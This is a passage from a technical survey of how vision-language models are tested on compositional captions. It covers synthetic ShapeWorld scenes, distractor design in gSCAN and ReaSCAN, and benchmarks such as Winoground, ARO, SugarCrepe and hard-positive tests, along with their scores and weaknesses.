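| Mixed pairs | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| Separate groups | 100% | 99% | 92% | 90% | 81% | 77% | 72% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the numbers get closer, as it would if the model were estimating rather than counting exactly. The model did slightly better with random placement than with mixed pairs, which should have been the easiest arrangement if it relied on pairing.

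The decline also resembles the one seen in people. By Weber's law, how easily people can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. Researchers summarise a person's precision by the ratio at which that person is right 75% of the time. For adults, this is usually given as about 1.14, or 8 objects against 7. For FiLM, it was about 1.11 with randomly placed or paired objects and 1.16 with separate groups.

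Nearly equal numbers were rare in training, so the model may just have had less practice with them. Kuhnle and Copestake counter that lack of practice should cause a more sudden drop. It should also hurt this model more than a second one trained only on "more than half" and "less than half" captions, which made up only about 8% of the first model's training data. But the two models did about equally well.

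That is decent evidence for estimation, but the model did not rely on number alone. At a ratio of 7:8, separating the two groups lowered its accuracy by 13 points. Kuhnle and Copestake also ran a version in which both kinds of object covered the same total area, so objects of the more numerous kind were smaller. Accuracy at 7:8 with random placement fell from 85% to 82%, which suggests that the model used area to some extent.

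Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, used similar controls to test seven models trained on large collections of images and text. The models had to choose from twelve options how many objects, from 1 to 100, were in an image. Their accuracy ranged from 16% to 84%. Keeping the total area constant did not make the task harder, and the average accuracy of the four best models rose slightly, from 77.8% to 79.1%. Fu and colleagues could read information about number from early layers of the image-processing part, and they link the differences between models mainly to the language part.

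A model can also estimate a proportion well and still use "most" differently from people. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) tested 240 people and five models on images of black squares and white circles. They had to estimate the proportion of squares and choose the best description from "a few", "some", "many" and "most". The two models trained to reason at length before answering estimated the proportions well. But people typically used "most" when they judged that 91% to 100% of the objects were squares, while those two models typically used it for a range somewhere between 51% and 70%.

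ShapeWorld's rule counts "most" as true in both ranges because both are more than half. Caption agreement therefore tests whether a model can identify when the word is true, but not when a person would choose it.

### Checking captions that a model writes

The same rules can check a model's own captions. *Going Beneath the Surface* (Xie, Sherborne and colleagues, 2020) trained two captioning models on ShapeWorld images. It parsed each caption they wrote with the English Resource Grammar, then checked the caption's meaning against the list of objects in the scene.

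This gives three scores. Grammaticality is the share of captions that the grammar can parse, and truthfulness is the share that are also true of the image. Diversity compares the number of different caption patterns the model uses with the number in ShapeWorld's own captions for the same images. Without the diversity score, a model could get full marks by writing "There is a shape" every time.

The better of the two models received the image again at every word, while the other received it only at the start. The better model learned to write grammatical sentences in fewer than 5,000 steps, but many of its sentences were false:

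| Captions the model learned to write | Share that were true |
|---|---|
| One object described, several in the scene | 100% |
| Spatial relation, two objects in the scene | more than 90% |
| Spatial relation, several objects in the scene | less than 60% |
| Exact count | 50% |
| Fraction | 46% |

A score of 50% here is better than guessing, because most of the grammatical sentences a model could write about a scene are false.

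The usual metrics for captions can miss such errors, because they compare a caption with reference captions and never with the image. BLEU, for instance, counts how many of its words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the references. Xie and colleagues give an image with these three true captions:

- A circle is above a green rectangle.
- A blue triangle is to the left of a semicircle.
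- A semicircle is below a gray triangle.

Suppose we use them as the references and score two new captions. The first is Xie and colleagues' example of a false caption. The second must be true, because it only turns the first reference around.

| New caption | True? | Single words found | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A semicircle is to the left of a triangle. | no | 9 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
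| A green rectangle is below a circle. | yes | 7 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |

BLEU multiplies the four proportions, takes the fourth root and slightly lowers the score of a caption that is shorter than the closest reference. The false caption scores 0.67, while the true one scores 0 because none of its four-word runs appear in the references. Some versions of BLEU adjust for zeros, but the false caption would still have more matches. Stock phrases such as "to the left of a" count as matches whichever object is on the left.

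In the experiment too, the model's BLEU scores were about equal for captions describing one object and captions relating two, although all of the single-object captions were true and fewer than 60% of the relational ones were. SPICE, a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in captions, fell late in training for scenes with a single object, even though the captions stayed true. This happened because SPICE pools the details of all ten reference captions and gives a caption a lower score for leaving some out.

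Checking truth directly avoids both problems, but it requires a complete list of what is in the image and a grammar that can parse whatever the model writes. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this is currently practical only with synthetic data and propose it as a supplement to the usual metrics.

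## 2020 to 2021: Choosing distractor objects so that every word matters

Suppose a model has to find "the small red square" in a scene that contains one square, a green circle and a blue triangle. The word "square" is enough to identify the right object, so the model's success is no evidence that it understands "small" or "red".

Kuhnle's generator has an optional check for such words. As it fills in a description, it records which objects in the scene fit, and it can reject any word that leaves this set unchanged. The five-object scene from earlier has three crosses, two of them yellow, plus a yellow pentagon and a red circle. "Yellow cross" passes the check because three objects are crosses and three are yellow, but only two are both. "Yellow pentagon" fails because the scene has only one pentagon, so "yellow" doesn't narrow the set. By default, ShapeWorld allows redundant words, which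 keeps its descriptions varied.

This check fits the words to the scene. A generator can also add objects to the scene until every word is needed.

### One object for each word

For each word, the generator adds an object that fits the rest of the description but not that word. Take "the small red square left of the blue circle". Besides the target and the blue circle, the scene needs six distractors:

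| Word | Object to add | Where | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | big red square | left of the blue circle | ignoring size |
| red | small blue square | left of the blue circle | ignoring the colour of the square |
| square | small red triangle | left of the blue circle | looking for any small red object |
| left | second small red square | right of the blue circle | ignoring or reversing the direction |
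| blue | red circle | right of the second small red square | measuring from any circle |
| circle | blue triangle | right of the second small red square | measuring from any blue object |

Because of the last two objects, the second small red square is to the left of a circle and of something blue, but not to the left of the blue circle. A model that ignores either "blue" or "circle" therefore has two candidates to choose from.

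A model that ignores one word will guess right half the time, and its mistakes suggest which word it ignored. If it picks the big red square, it ignored "small". If it picks the second small red square, it could have ignored "left", "blue" or "circle". Ignoring several words at once only adds to the objects that fit the caption, so the scene needs no further objects to detect it.

The colours of the distractors also make word order matter. "The small blue square left of the red circle" and "the blue circle left of the small red square" use exactly the same words as the original description, and each fits an object in the scene. A model that discards word order has no basis for choosing among the three objects.

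A model can still find the target without looking for the blue circle. The second small red square has to be to the right of the circle, so the target is always the leftmost of the two squares. No arrangement can prevent this if "left" only compares horizontal positions and there is one blue circle. A relation such as "in the same row as" does not have this problem.

The caption must also be false for the distractors to matter. "There is a small red square to the left of the blue circle" stays true however many distractors the scene contains, so a model that ignores half the words is right to accept it. If the generator replaces the target with an unrelated object, the caption becomes false, but the distractors will still lead a model that ignores any one of the six content words to accept it.

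Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, had already used a simple version of this for yes/no questions. Each image in their SQOOP dataset shows five letters or digits, and the question asks, for example, whether an A is to the left of a B. When the answer is no, the image still contains both letters, with the A to the left of something else and something else to the left of the B, as in the row D, B, A, C. A model has to relate the A to the B, because "A is left of something" and "something is left of B" are both true.

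Photographs are harder to adapt. *Cops-Ref* (2020) describes a test in which a model has to find an object from a description, with whole photographs added as distractors. Some distractors contain an object of the same category as the target, some contain an object with the same category and attributes, and some contain all the objects mentioned but in different relations. The dataset excludes any description that has too few suitable photographs.

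### Commands in a grid world

The best evidence on the effect of choosing distractors comes from a different task, following written commands. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, in which an agent stands on a grid, usually six cells by six, among circles, squares and cylinders. Given a command such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously", the model must output a sequence of steps and turns, which is marked correct only if the whole sequence is right. The model receives the contents of each cell as a list of properties, so it does not have to recognise anything in an image.

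gSCAN included one kind of deliberate distractor. If the command mentions a size, the grid also contains a similar object of another size. The generator picked the other objects at random from those that did not fit the command, and their number depended on the wording. Choosing an object at random would therefore be right 50% of the time for "the square", 17% for "the red square" and 8% for "the small red square".

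The baseline model scored 98% on ordinary test commands but 24% on commands whose target was a red square, which had never been a target in training. Among those commands, it scored 53% on "the square", where chance was 50%, and 8% on "the red square", where chance was 17%. The different chance levels account for much of the gap between these two scores.

In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) argued that a model could solve gSCAN without working out how the words of a command combine. Someone could read the words of "walk to the red square cautiously" in any order and still know what to do, because the command mentions only one object. In the test of whether models could combine "yellow" and "square", both words were necessary in only 62.7% of the examples. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, shape alone in 10.6%, and either word alone in 1.4%.

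ReaSCAN adds clauses, so that a command can ask for a small cylinder in the same row as one object and the same column as another. It chooses distractors in three main ways:

- **Attributes.** The program changes a word in the command, such as "cylinder" to "circle", and adds objects so that the changed command would lead to a different target.
- **Word order.** It swaps the attributes of two objects in the command and adds what the swapped version describes.
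- **Relations.** It adds objects that satisfy one of the clauses but not the other.

The program adds random objects where these methods do not apply, up to 16 objects in total. Extra objects can create a second valid target. To prevent this, the program represents the command and the grid as networks of objects and relations, and starts the grid again unless the command matches exactly one target.

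Even ReaSCAN does not make every word matter in every grid. Wu and colleagues calculate that a complete set of distractors for a two-clause command could exceed 600 objects, but the grid has 36 cells. They therefore sample distractors, and only about 60% of the two-clause examples have an attribute distractor.

### Random and chosen distractors compared

Wu and colleagues generated two sets of two-clause commands, one with chosen distractors and one with only random ones, and trained models separately on each set. One model, M-LSTM, is a version of the gSCAN baseline. Another, GCN-LSTM, represents each object separately and passes information between objects.

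| Commands and distractors | M-LSTM | GCN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| No clauses, chosen distractors | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| Two clauses, random distractors | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Two clauses, chosen distractors | 52.8% | 96.9% |

With random distractors, longer commands seem barely harder than short ones. Choosing the distractors lowers M-LSTM's score by 37 points but GCN-LSTM's by only one, so the harder grids contain enough information to find the target.

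When M-LSTM trained on commands with no clauses, one clause and two clauses together, it scored 73% on the two-clause commands with chosen distractors, so the drop does not show that it could not learn to use all the words. Part of the drop therefore came from the difficulty of learning from hard examples alone, as with FiLM and the relational captions in the previous section. A more direct test would be to train a model with random distractors and add chosen ones only at test time.

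ReaSCAN also tests new combinations. The last column below gives results from *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022) for a transformer, a network built around attention.

| What is new in the test | M-LSTM | GCN-LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "yellow square" | 50.4% | 92.3% | 99.6% |
| Red squares as targets | 14.7% | 42.1% | 93.1% |
| The words "small" and "cylinder" together | 51.0% | 87.5% | 98.9% |
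| Two objects never mentioned together | 52.2% | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Two relations never mentioned together | 39.4% | 52.8% | 86.0% |
| A third clause | 49.7% | 57.0% | 76.3% |
| A clause inside another clause | 25.7% | 22.1% | 27.3% |

GCN-LSTM had scored 99% on yellow squares and 80% on red squares in gSCAN. Wu and colleagues conclude that gSCAN had overestimated the model's abilities. That seems right, although ReaSCAN's longer commands may also have lowered the model's scores. The transformer's results show that, a year later, a fairly simple network could handle most of these tests.

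The test in the last row was unfair. In training, "and" and "that is" both joined a clause to the first object. A test command might ask for a square that is in the same row as a cylinder that is in the same column as a circle. The second "that is" applies to the cylinder, but nothing in the training data showed this. Sikarwar and colleagues found that the transformer gave the same answer 93% of the time when they replaced the second "that is" with "and". After they added nested commands to the training data, it scored 85.6% on commands with one more level of nesting.

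Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) also added relations to gSCAN in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*. For "a blue square next to a red circle", the grid might contain another blue square, north of a magenta circle. Their transformer scored 95% on familiar combinations but 64% when the target or reference object was a red square, which had never filled either role in training. The later transformer scored 98.6% on the red-square test.

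### What carries over to captions

A model can score low on following commands for reasons unrelated to understanding a description. In one gSCAN test, models had seen "pull" and "while spinning" in training, but never together. Qiu and colleagues' transformer reached the correct position in 88% of these examples but produced the correct sequence of actions in only 22%.

In ReaSCAN, actions matter much less. When Sikarwar and colleagues added the target's location to each command, accuracy rose to 99.9% on every test, so nearly all the errors came from finding the object. That task involves the same problems of attributes, relations and word order as understanding a caption. The method of choosing distractors also applies to captions, but the percentages can't be carried over, because with captions the model must also recognize the objects in the picture, and answering "true" or "false" has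 a different chance level from choosing a target.

### Crowding and new clues

The worked example needs eight objects where two would have made the description true. Fitting the extra objects into an image makes the shapes smaller or more crowded, and a model may fail because it cannot make them out. Each similar object added also makes captions about quantities harder to check, since the model has more to count. Objects can also interfere with each other inside a model and cause errors, which a later section covers.

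A model given a list of properties does not have to recognise objects, but the list must be unambiguous. In ReaSCAN, an object can sit in the corner of a box, and the original encoding added the two sets of properties together. If one was red and the other blue, the model could not tell which was which. Sikarwar and colleagues gave the box its own entries, and accuracy on new pairs of relations rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, so the original encoding had caused part of what looked like a failure of binding.

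Distractors chosen to make every word matter can also give the answer away. In the worked example, five of the eight objects are red, four are squares, and most can be small, because the generator built the scene around a small red square. A model could narrow the choice to two objects by picking the most common properties, without reading the description. gSCAN's size rule had a similar weakness. When commands used "small" for a circle of a size that the word had never described before, the baseline scored 35% overall but 53% when the command also mentioned the colour. The scene always contained two circles of that colour, so Ruis and colleagues suggest that the baseline was choosing between them at random.

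The remedy is to pair each scene with several descriptions, so that the big red square left of the blue circle is the right answer as often as the small one. An image-only baseline should then score no better than chance.

To separate crowding from ignored words, a tester can keep the caption and the number of objects the same and vary only whether the distractors compete with the target:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
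|---|---|
| Low accuracy with both kinds of distractor | The model cannot cope with the number of objects, or never learned the task. |
| Low accuracy only with competing distractors | The model ignores some words or confuses similar objects. |
| Image-only baseline above chance | The choice of objects reveals the answer. |

Simple captions about each object in the same crowded scene, such as "There is a big red square", can then show whether the model recognises the objects it confuses.

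These changes are best limited to the test scenes, because removing objects from the training scenes changes what the model can learn. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) describes a version of SQOOP whose images contain only the two objects mentioned in the question. It was designed to be harder because the training images are less varied. Kuhnle's relation network could not reliably learn captions about single-object scenes in 100,000 steps, but it reached 99% when the scenes had two objects.

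SQOOP also has a control for testing new combinations. Bahdanau and colleagues trained models either on every pair of letters and digits or on pairs that gave each left-hand object only one right-hand partner. FiLM's error rate was below 1% after training on every pair, but about 35% on new pairs after the restricted training. Images had five objects in both cases, so crowding cannot explain the difference. The relation network failed even when trained on every pair, so its errors on new pairs are not evidence about composition. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026), which still uses SQOOP, adds that a high score shows only that a model can recombine objects in simple spatial relations, a much narrower ability than compositional reasoning in general.

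## 2022 to 2024: False captions for photographs, and how text alone can pass

Nearly all the models described so far had trained on data much like their test data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Researchers could test such a model without first training it on their own captions. Because it had learned from web images, many researchers went back to photographs and altered only the captions.

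The scores in this section come from models built in 2024 or earlier and don't indicate what current models can do.

### How a dual encoder learns

CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the image into a vector and another does the same for the text. The match score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is high when they point in similar directions. In training, CLIP receives 32,768 images and their captions at a time and has to work out which caption belongs to which image. The loss for image j is

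−log [ exp(S_jj / τ) / Σ_k exp(S_jk / τ) ]

where S_jk is the similarity of image j and caption k, the sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ is a learned number that sets how much small differences in similarity count. The full loss also includes the same calculation from each caption's side. It is low when an image's own caption scores well above the other 32,767.

CLIP could learn about word order, since its text network reads the words in sequence, but the training may not reward it. Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a horse eating grass, along with its correct caption and the caption "the grass is eating the horse". If the model gave both captions the same score, it could assign the right one a probability of at most 50%, and the loss for that image would be at least log 2, or 0.69. If the other captions are instead about kitchens and bicycles, the words "horse" and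 "grass" are enough to identify the right one, and the loss can be close to zero.

Radford and colleagues chose this task because it was efficient. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted the words as an unordered collection, or "bag of words". Switching from prediction to matching made learning another four times faster.

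Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how much word order matters for matching images to captions. They shuffled all the words in the captions of 5,000 photographs and had models find a correct caption for each image. CLIP's success rate fell from 50% to 34%, and the rate for BLIP, a 2022 model, fell from 81% to 69%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such losses marginal, which understates CLIP's drop. Still, 34% is far above chance with thousands of captions to choose from, and shuffled text is so unlike normal captions that some of the drop may have little to do with lost meaning. They also cite *A Fistful of Words* (2021) as showing that a model can train on unordered words alone without becoming much worse at classifying images.

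### The same words in two orders

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested word order directly. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions that use the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the captions and searched a commercial photo library for matching images.

| | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | Group score (every matching right) |
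|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Best model on each measure | 38% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8% |

A model can score below chance simply by favouring one of the two photographs whichever caption it receives. It then gets no credit for choosing images, while a model that guesses at random is sometimes right. Thrush and colleagues found this pattern when both photographs came from the same series and looked alike. Most models then had a group score of zero.

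Under the same rule, a blind baseline that receives only the captions cannot get any item right, because it must rank the same caption higher for both images.

But Winoground tests more than composition. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a zebra. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) examined such difficulties, and *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites estimates that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. Some items are also too easy. In a group of 26, the swap often changes the meanings of the words themselves, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". CLIP got 10 of those 26 right, but only 22 of the other 374.

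### Larger tests from annotated photographs

With 400 items on many topics, Winoground is too small to show which relations or attributes models get wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built ARO, which has more than 50,000 items. They used Visual Genome, a set of over 100,000 photographs for which people have listed the objects, attributes and relations. A program picks two large objects, crops the photograph around them and fills in a caption template. The false caption swaps either the objects ("the grass is eating the horse") or the attributes ("the open cat and the crouched door"). Two further tests pair an ordinary caption with four scrambled versions of it.

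| Model | Relations (chance 50%) | Attributes (chance 50%) | Scrambled captions, COCO photographs (chance 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 62% | 46% |
| BLIP | 59% | 88% | 32% |
| X-VLM | 73% | 87% | 36% |
| Flava | 24% | 73% | 4% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that models like these often behave like bags of words. That is a good description of how little the models used word order to understand the image, but it isn't literally true, because both CLIP and Flava reacted to word order in some way. A model that discarded order could not tell a caption from its scrambled versions, yet CLIP chose the original more than twice as often as chance, and Flava almost never chose it.

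Captions with "to the left of" and "to the right of" make up about 65% of the relation items, and all the models scored between 49% and 52% on them. The relation scores in the table hide this because they average over relations, giving these two no more weight than rare ones such as "feeding". *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which seems to have counted every item equally, reports 51% for the same version of CLIP.

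Yuksekgonul and colleagues then trained CLIP further on photographs with ordinary captions, and trained a second version, NegCLIP, with swapped captions and similar-looking photographs added to each batch. NegCLIP reached 81% on relations, an apparently large improvement. The results for individual relations are much less encouraging:

| Relation | CLIP | Further training, ordinary captions | NegCLIP |
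|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 47% | 88% | 99% |
| sitting on | 58% | 78% | 97% |
| in front of | 54% | 70% | 75% |
| behind | 56% | 34% | 29% |
| to the left of | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| to the right of | 49% | 50% | 50% |

NegCLIP did best on relations where one order is absurd. Without seeing the photograph, a model can reject a caption in which a shirt wears a person. For "left" and "right", where neither order is more plausible, NegCLIP learned nothing. It scored high on "in front of" and low on "behind", and the two scores average 52%. The model may favour captions that mention the person first. It would then accept "the man is in front of the wall" and reject "the wall is behind the man", though both are likely to be true in a photograph of a man. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not suggest this, but it fits the numbers better than an improved grasp of space.

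Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, also started from Visual Genome but asked different questions, including whether models can handle new combinations of familiar words. Researchers can't withhold a combination such as "red square" from a model already trained on web data, so Ma and colleagues searched the captions of three public training sets to find which combinations each set contained. The resulting test had more than 370,000 image-caption pairs. Models chose the true caption over false ones up to 12 percentage points less often when it contained a combination absent from their training set. The decline was largest for models trained on the largest set.

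They also tested models on longer captions, which contained 4 to 12 objects, attributes and relations. The program made 183,855 false captions for this test by replacing a word, swapping two words or adding a negation. Accuracy fell as captions grew longer, and was often close to chance for the longest. Neither larger models nor more training data clearly helped.

### Picking the true caption without the image

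Hsieh and colleagues noticed that many of these false captions are implausible or ungrammatical. CREPE includes "Olives and grapes inside a plate" and "Right has word another word. There is a words." They therefore tried two models that receive no image. Vera estimates whether a statement is plausible, and the other model checks its grammar. Each picks the caption it scores higher. The table compares the better of the two with the best of 17 CLIP models. The false captions in VL-CheckList, another 2022 test, replace one word or phrase.

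| Test | Best text-only model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replaced word | 44% | 28% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 71% | 33% |
| CREPE, negation | 66% | 31% |
| ARO, relations | 62% | 54% |
| ARO, attributes | 83% | 63% |
| ARO, scrambled COCO captions | 74% | 45% |
| ARO, scrambled Flickr30k captions | 76% | 52% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82% | 88% |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 74% | 70% |
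| VL-CheckList, relations | 86% | 77% |

The text-only models scored higher on nine tests out of ten. BLIP's 88% on ARO's attributes also looks less impressive, since Vera scored 83% without the photographs.

The way ShapeWorld's program sampled captions let models infer answers from the text alone. With false captions for photographs, the clues in the text come mostly from facts about the world. A swap that makes a caption false of its photograph often makes it false of every photograph, as when "the horse eats the grass" becomes "the grass eats the horse."

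Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to fix this problem. They had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible false captions, and people removed any that were still true of the image. They then calculated how strongly the two text-only models, Vera and the grammar model, preferred the true caption in each remaining pair. To balance the set, they matched each pair they kept with another on which both models' preferences were reversed and about equally strong. This left 7,512 pairs.

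Vera now scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on the seven kinds of false caption, and the grammar model scored exactly 50%. But Hsieh and colleagues had used the same two models to select the data, so the models could hardly have scored above chance. The researchers acknowledge that other clues may remain. One may be authorship, because people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones.

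CLIP models still did poorly on some captions after the repair. Of the 17 models, 15 rejected a caption with a replaced object more than 90% of the time, but all 17 scored between 50% and 75% when the false caption swapped two objects or two attributes. People scored at least 99%. These results largely supported the original diagnosis, and with better evidence. The models recognised what was in the picture but often failed at binding.

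What did not survive was much of the apparent progress. Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP on false captions and compared it with a version trained on ordinary ones. They measured the improvement both on SugarCrepe and on captions made by the older methods for photographs from the same collection:

| False captions used in training and testing | Gain on older-style captions | Gain on SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
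| Replaced words | 17.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Swapped words | 25.7 points | 5.4 points |

Training on negated captions raised accuracy on older-style negations to 99.5%. Only the false captions contained an added "no" or "not", so a model could reach that accuracy by detecting those words. SugarCrepe leaves out negation for this reason.

### True captions that models learned to reject

In all these tests, every caption that a program edits is false, so a model can do well by learning to recognise edits. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added edits that leave the caption true, called hard positives. For "cutting board next to pan", the false caption replaces "next to" with "far from", and the hard positive replaces it with "near". For "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched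 cat".

A model passes an item only if it ranks both true captions above the false one. Three captions can come in six orders, two of which have the false one last, so guessing scores 33.3%. Guessing would score 50% with only one true caption, so a drop of about 17 points is no sign of a problem by itself. These are the results for replaced words:

| Model | Original caption beats the false one | Both true captions beat it |
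|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| SVLC (trained on replaced words) | 76.6% | 44.5% |
| DAC-LLM (trained on replaced words and longer descriptions) | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| Trained on true and false edits | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| People | 97% | 97% |

SVLC is 15 points better than CLIP on the usual measure, but two points worse when the reworded caption also counts. DAC-LLM's advantage over CLIP shrinks from 26 points to two. Its average match scores suggest why: 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the false ones and 0.131 for the reworded true ones, so it penalised a harmless synonym slightly more than a real error. CLIP's averages were 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229, which are in the right order but very close together.

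Kamath and colleagues' explanation is that every small edit in these models' training data made the caption false, so the models could identify false captions just by detecting the edit. ShapeWorld's withheld combinations caused a similar problem, since "red square" appeared only in false training captions.

The losses varied with the model and the type of edit. On replaced words, NegCLIP, which was trained on swaps, lost about as much as guessing would. On swapped captions, the models trained on false captions lost only slightly more than CLIP, an average of 12.5 points compared with 10.9. Training on both kinds of edit helped most with synonyms, but the resulting model still scored 39 points below people.

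A hypernym caption tests something similar, because it also differs from the expected description but is still true. However, a synonym should preserve the meaning, whereas "a red shape" gives less information than "a red square" and is true of more scenes. A model that scores matches could reasonably rank the hypernym caption a little lower, provided that it still ranks it above a false one. Synonyms can also introduce unfamiliar wording. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, "brown grass" becomes "chestnut grass", a phrase that few people would use, and a model may reject it for that reason. The word "shape" appeared throughout the training of ShapeWorld's models, so unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain why one of them rejected hypernym captions.

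### What photographs gain and lose

*HNC* (Hard Negative Captions; Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues, 2026) came closest to giving photographs ShapeWorld's range of captions. The online copy is from 2026, but the work belongs to this period because it cites research up to 2023 and tests models from 2019 to 2022. Its twelve caption types cover attributes, relations, counts, existence and logical combinations, as in "There are fewer apples than jars" and "The cat is in front of either the door or the curtain". To make a caption false, the program usually takes the wrong word from elsewhere in the same photograph, much as ShapeWorld takes a colour from a distractor object. For the test set, people wrote captions for 100 photographs and were told to make the true and false versions equally plausible.

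One of the models, VisualBERT, scored 48% before training on these captions and 68% afterwards. It reached 78% on simple attributes but only 59% on pairs of relations joined by "and". The same training raised its score on VALSE, a separate test of similar abilities, from 48% to 54%, so much of what it learned was probably specific to HNC's captions.

The main advantage of photographs is that they resemble the images these models learned from. If CLIP cannot tell left from right in a photograph, an unfamiliar drawing style cannot explain the failure. Tests that use photographs can also cover far more language. ARO has 48 relations, including "eating" and "wearing", which coloured shapes cannot illustrate.

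But the list of what a photograph contains is never complete. If someone has noted that a dog is white but not that it is furry, a program can replace "white" with "furry" and label the new caption false when it is true. Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing opposites or words from the same broad category. Even so, people who checked a sample confirmed only about 70% of the swapped and negated captions as false, so a model that understood every caption perfectly would still lose marks.

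Photographs also make it hard to separate what is true of the image from what is likely in general. A photograph can show a horse eating grass but not grass eating a horse, so a model can reject the second caption without using the image. In a generated scene, a red square is as likely to be left of a blue circle as right of it, and the program can draw both. Each caption is then true of one image and false of the other, so preferring one wording doesn't help a model. Winoground's experts did find photographs to match both orders of their captions, but they had to search by hand and stopped at 400 items.

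## 2022 to 2025: Controlled scenes for models pretrained on web images

Several groups still tested pretrained models but went back to making their own images, so that they could show the same objects in opposite arrangements. Four such tests appeared between late 2022 and the end of 2023. Their images range from plain rendered shapes to real photographs, so the tests also help show how much the look of the images matters. Most of the models tested are CLIP, its variants and others of the same period, such as BLIP and Flava.

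### Rendered shapes and animals

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) rendered CLEVR-style images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP had to pick the right caption out of five, so guessing would score 20%. On images with one object, it scored between 92% and 98%, depending on the combinations of colour and shape shown.

In the second test, each image contained two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, but the caption still named only one. The wrong options for "red cube" included "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two random ones. CLIP's score dropped to between 7% and 31%.

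Comparing CLIP's score with the 20% chance level makes CLIP look better than it is here. A model that recognised both colours and both shapes, but not which colour went with which shape, could rule out the random options, guess among the other three and score 33%. CLIP did no better than that, and its mistakes were consistent with such guessing. Lewis and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of its wrong answers had both the wrong colour and the wrong shape.

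The third test used captions such as "cube behind sphere". Two of the wrong options described the opposite arrangement of the same shapes, and the other two named a shape that was not in the image. CLIP scored 27% on the main set of images, 15% on cubes in front of spheres, and 0% on cylinders in front of cubes. Guessing would have scored higher than 0%. On the images of cylinders in front of cubes, exactly half of the wrong answers swapped the shapes and the other half reversed the relation, as would happen if CLIP always picked the same false caption, such as "cylinder behind cube".

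*PUG* (2023), by a group that included researchers at Meta, introduced a more realistic test built with the Unreal Engine, software for making video games. Each of its 43,560 images shows at most two animals, drawn from a set of 32, in one of ten settings, such as a desert or a boxing ring. The scenes build up one element at a time, from an empty background to one animal, then two, then two with different colours or textures. If a model cannot identify which side an elephant is on, testers can check whether it recognises the elephant at all.

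Most models recognised the backgrounds. Their accuracy at naming a single animal varied widely, and it was much lower for two animals. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because the models chose from 320 captions for one animal and 5,120 for two. A second version of the test avoids this problem by offering only the true caption and one false one, so chance accuracy is always 50%.

| What the two captions disagree about | Scores of the ten models |
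|---|---|
| One animal: left or right of the picture | 47–52% |
| One animal: top or bottom | 50–67% |
| Two animals: which is on the left | 53–56% |
| Two animals: which is at the top | 51–60% |
| Two animals: which is blue and which is red | 52–57% |
| Two animals: which looks like grass and which like stone | 50–57% |

The first row has only one animal, so it does not involve binding. Even there, the models apparently couldn't use the words "left" and "right".

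The colour and texture rows are flawed because the blue or grass animal is always on the left. If the captions also describe the left animal first, the true caption always mentions blue before red, and a model could learn to pass without the image. The low scores are still informative because these models had not trained on the test, but a high score from a model that had trained on it would need to be compared with a baseline that sees only the captions.

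### Staged and composite photographs

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, took real photographs of household objects that they placed by hand. They kept the camera on a tripod and photographed each pair in four arrangements. For example, a mug might be on a table, under it, to its left or to its right. In about half of the 820 photographs, both objects stand on a black tabletop, and "in front of" and "behind" replace "on" and "under".

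The model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Since there is a photograph for every arrangement, always choosing the caption that puts the mug on the table scores 25%, the same as guessing. People scored 100% on a sample. The 18 models scored between 24% and 48%, including two standard versions of CLIP at 26% and 31%.

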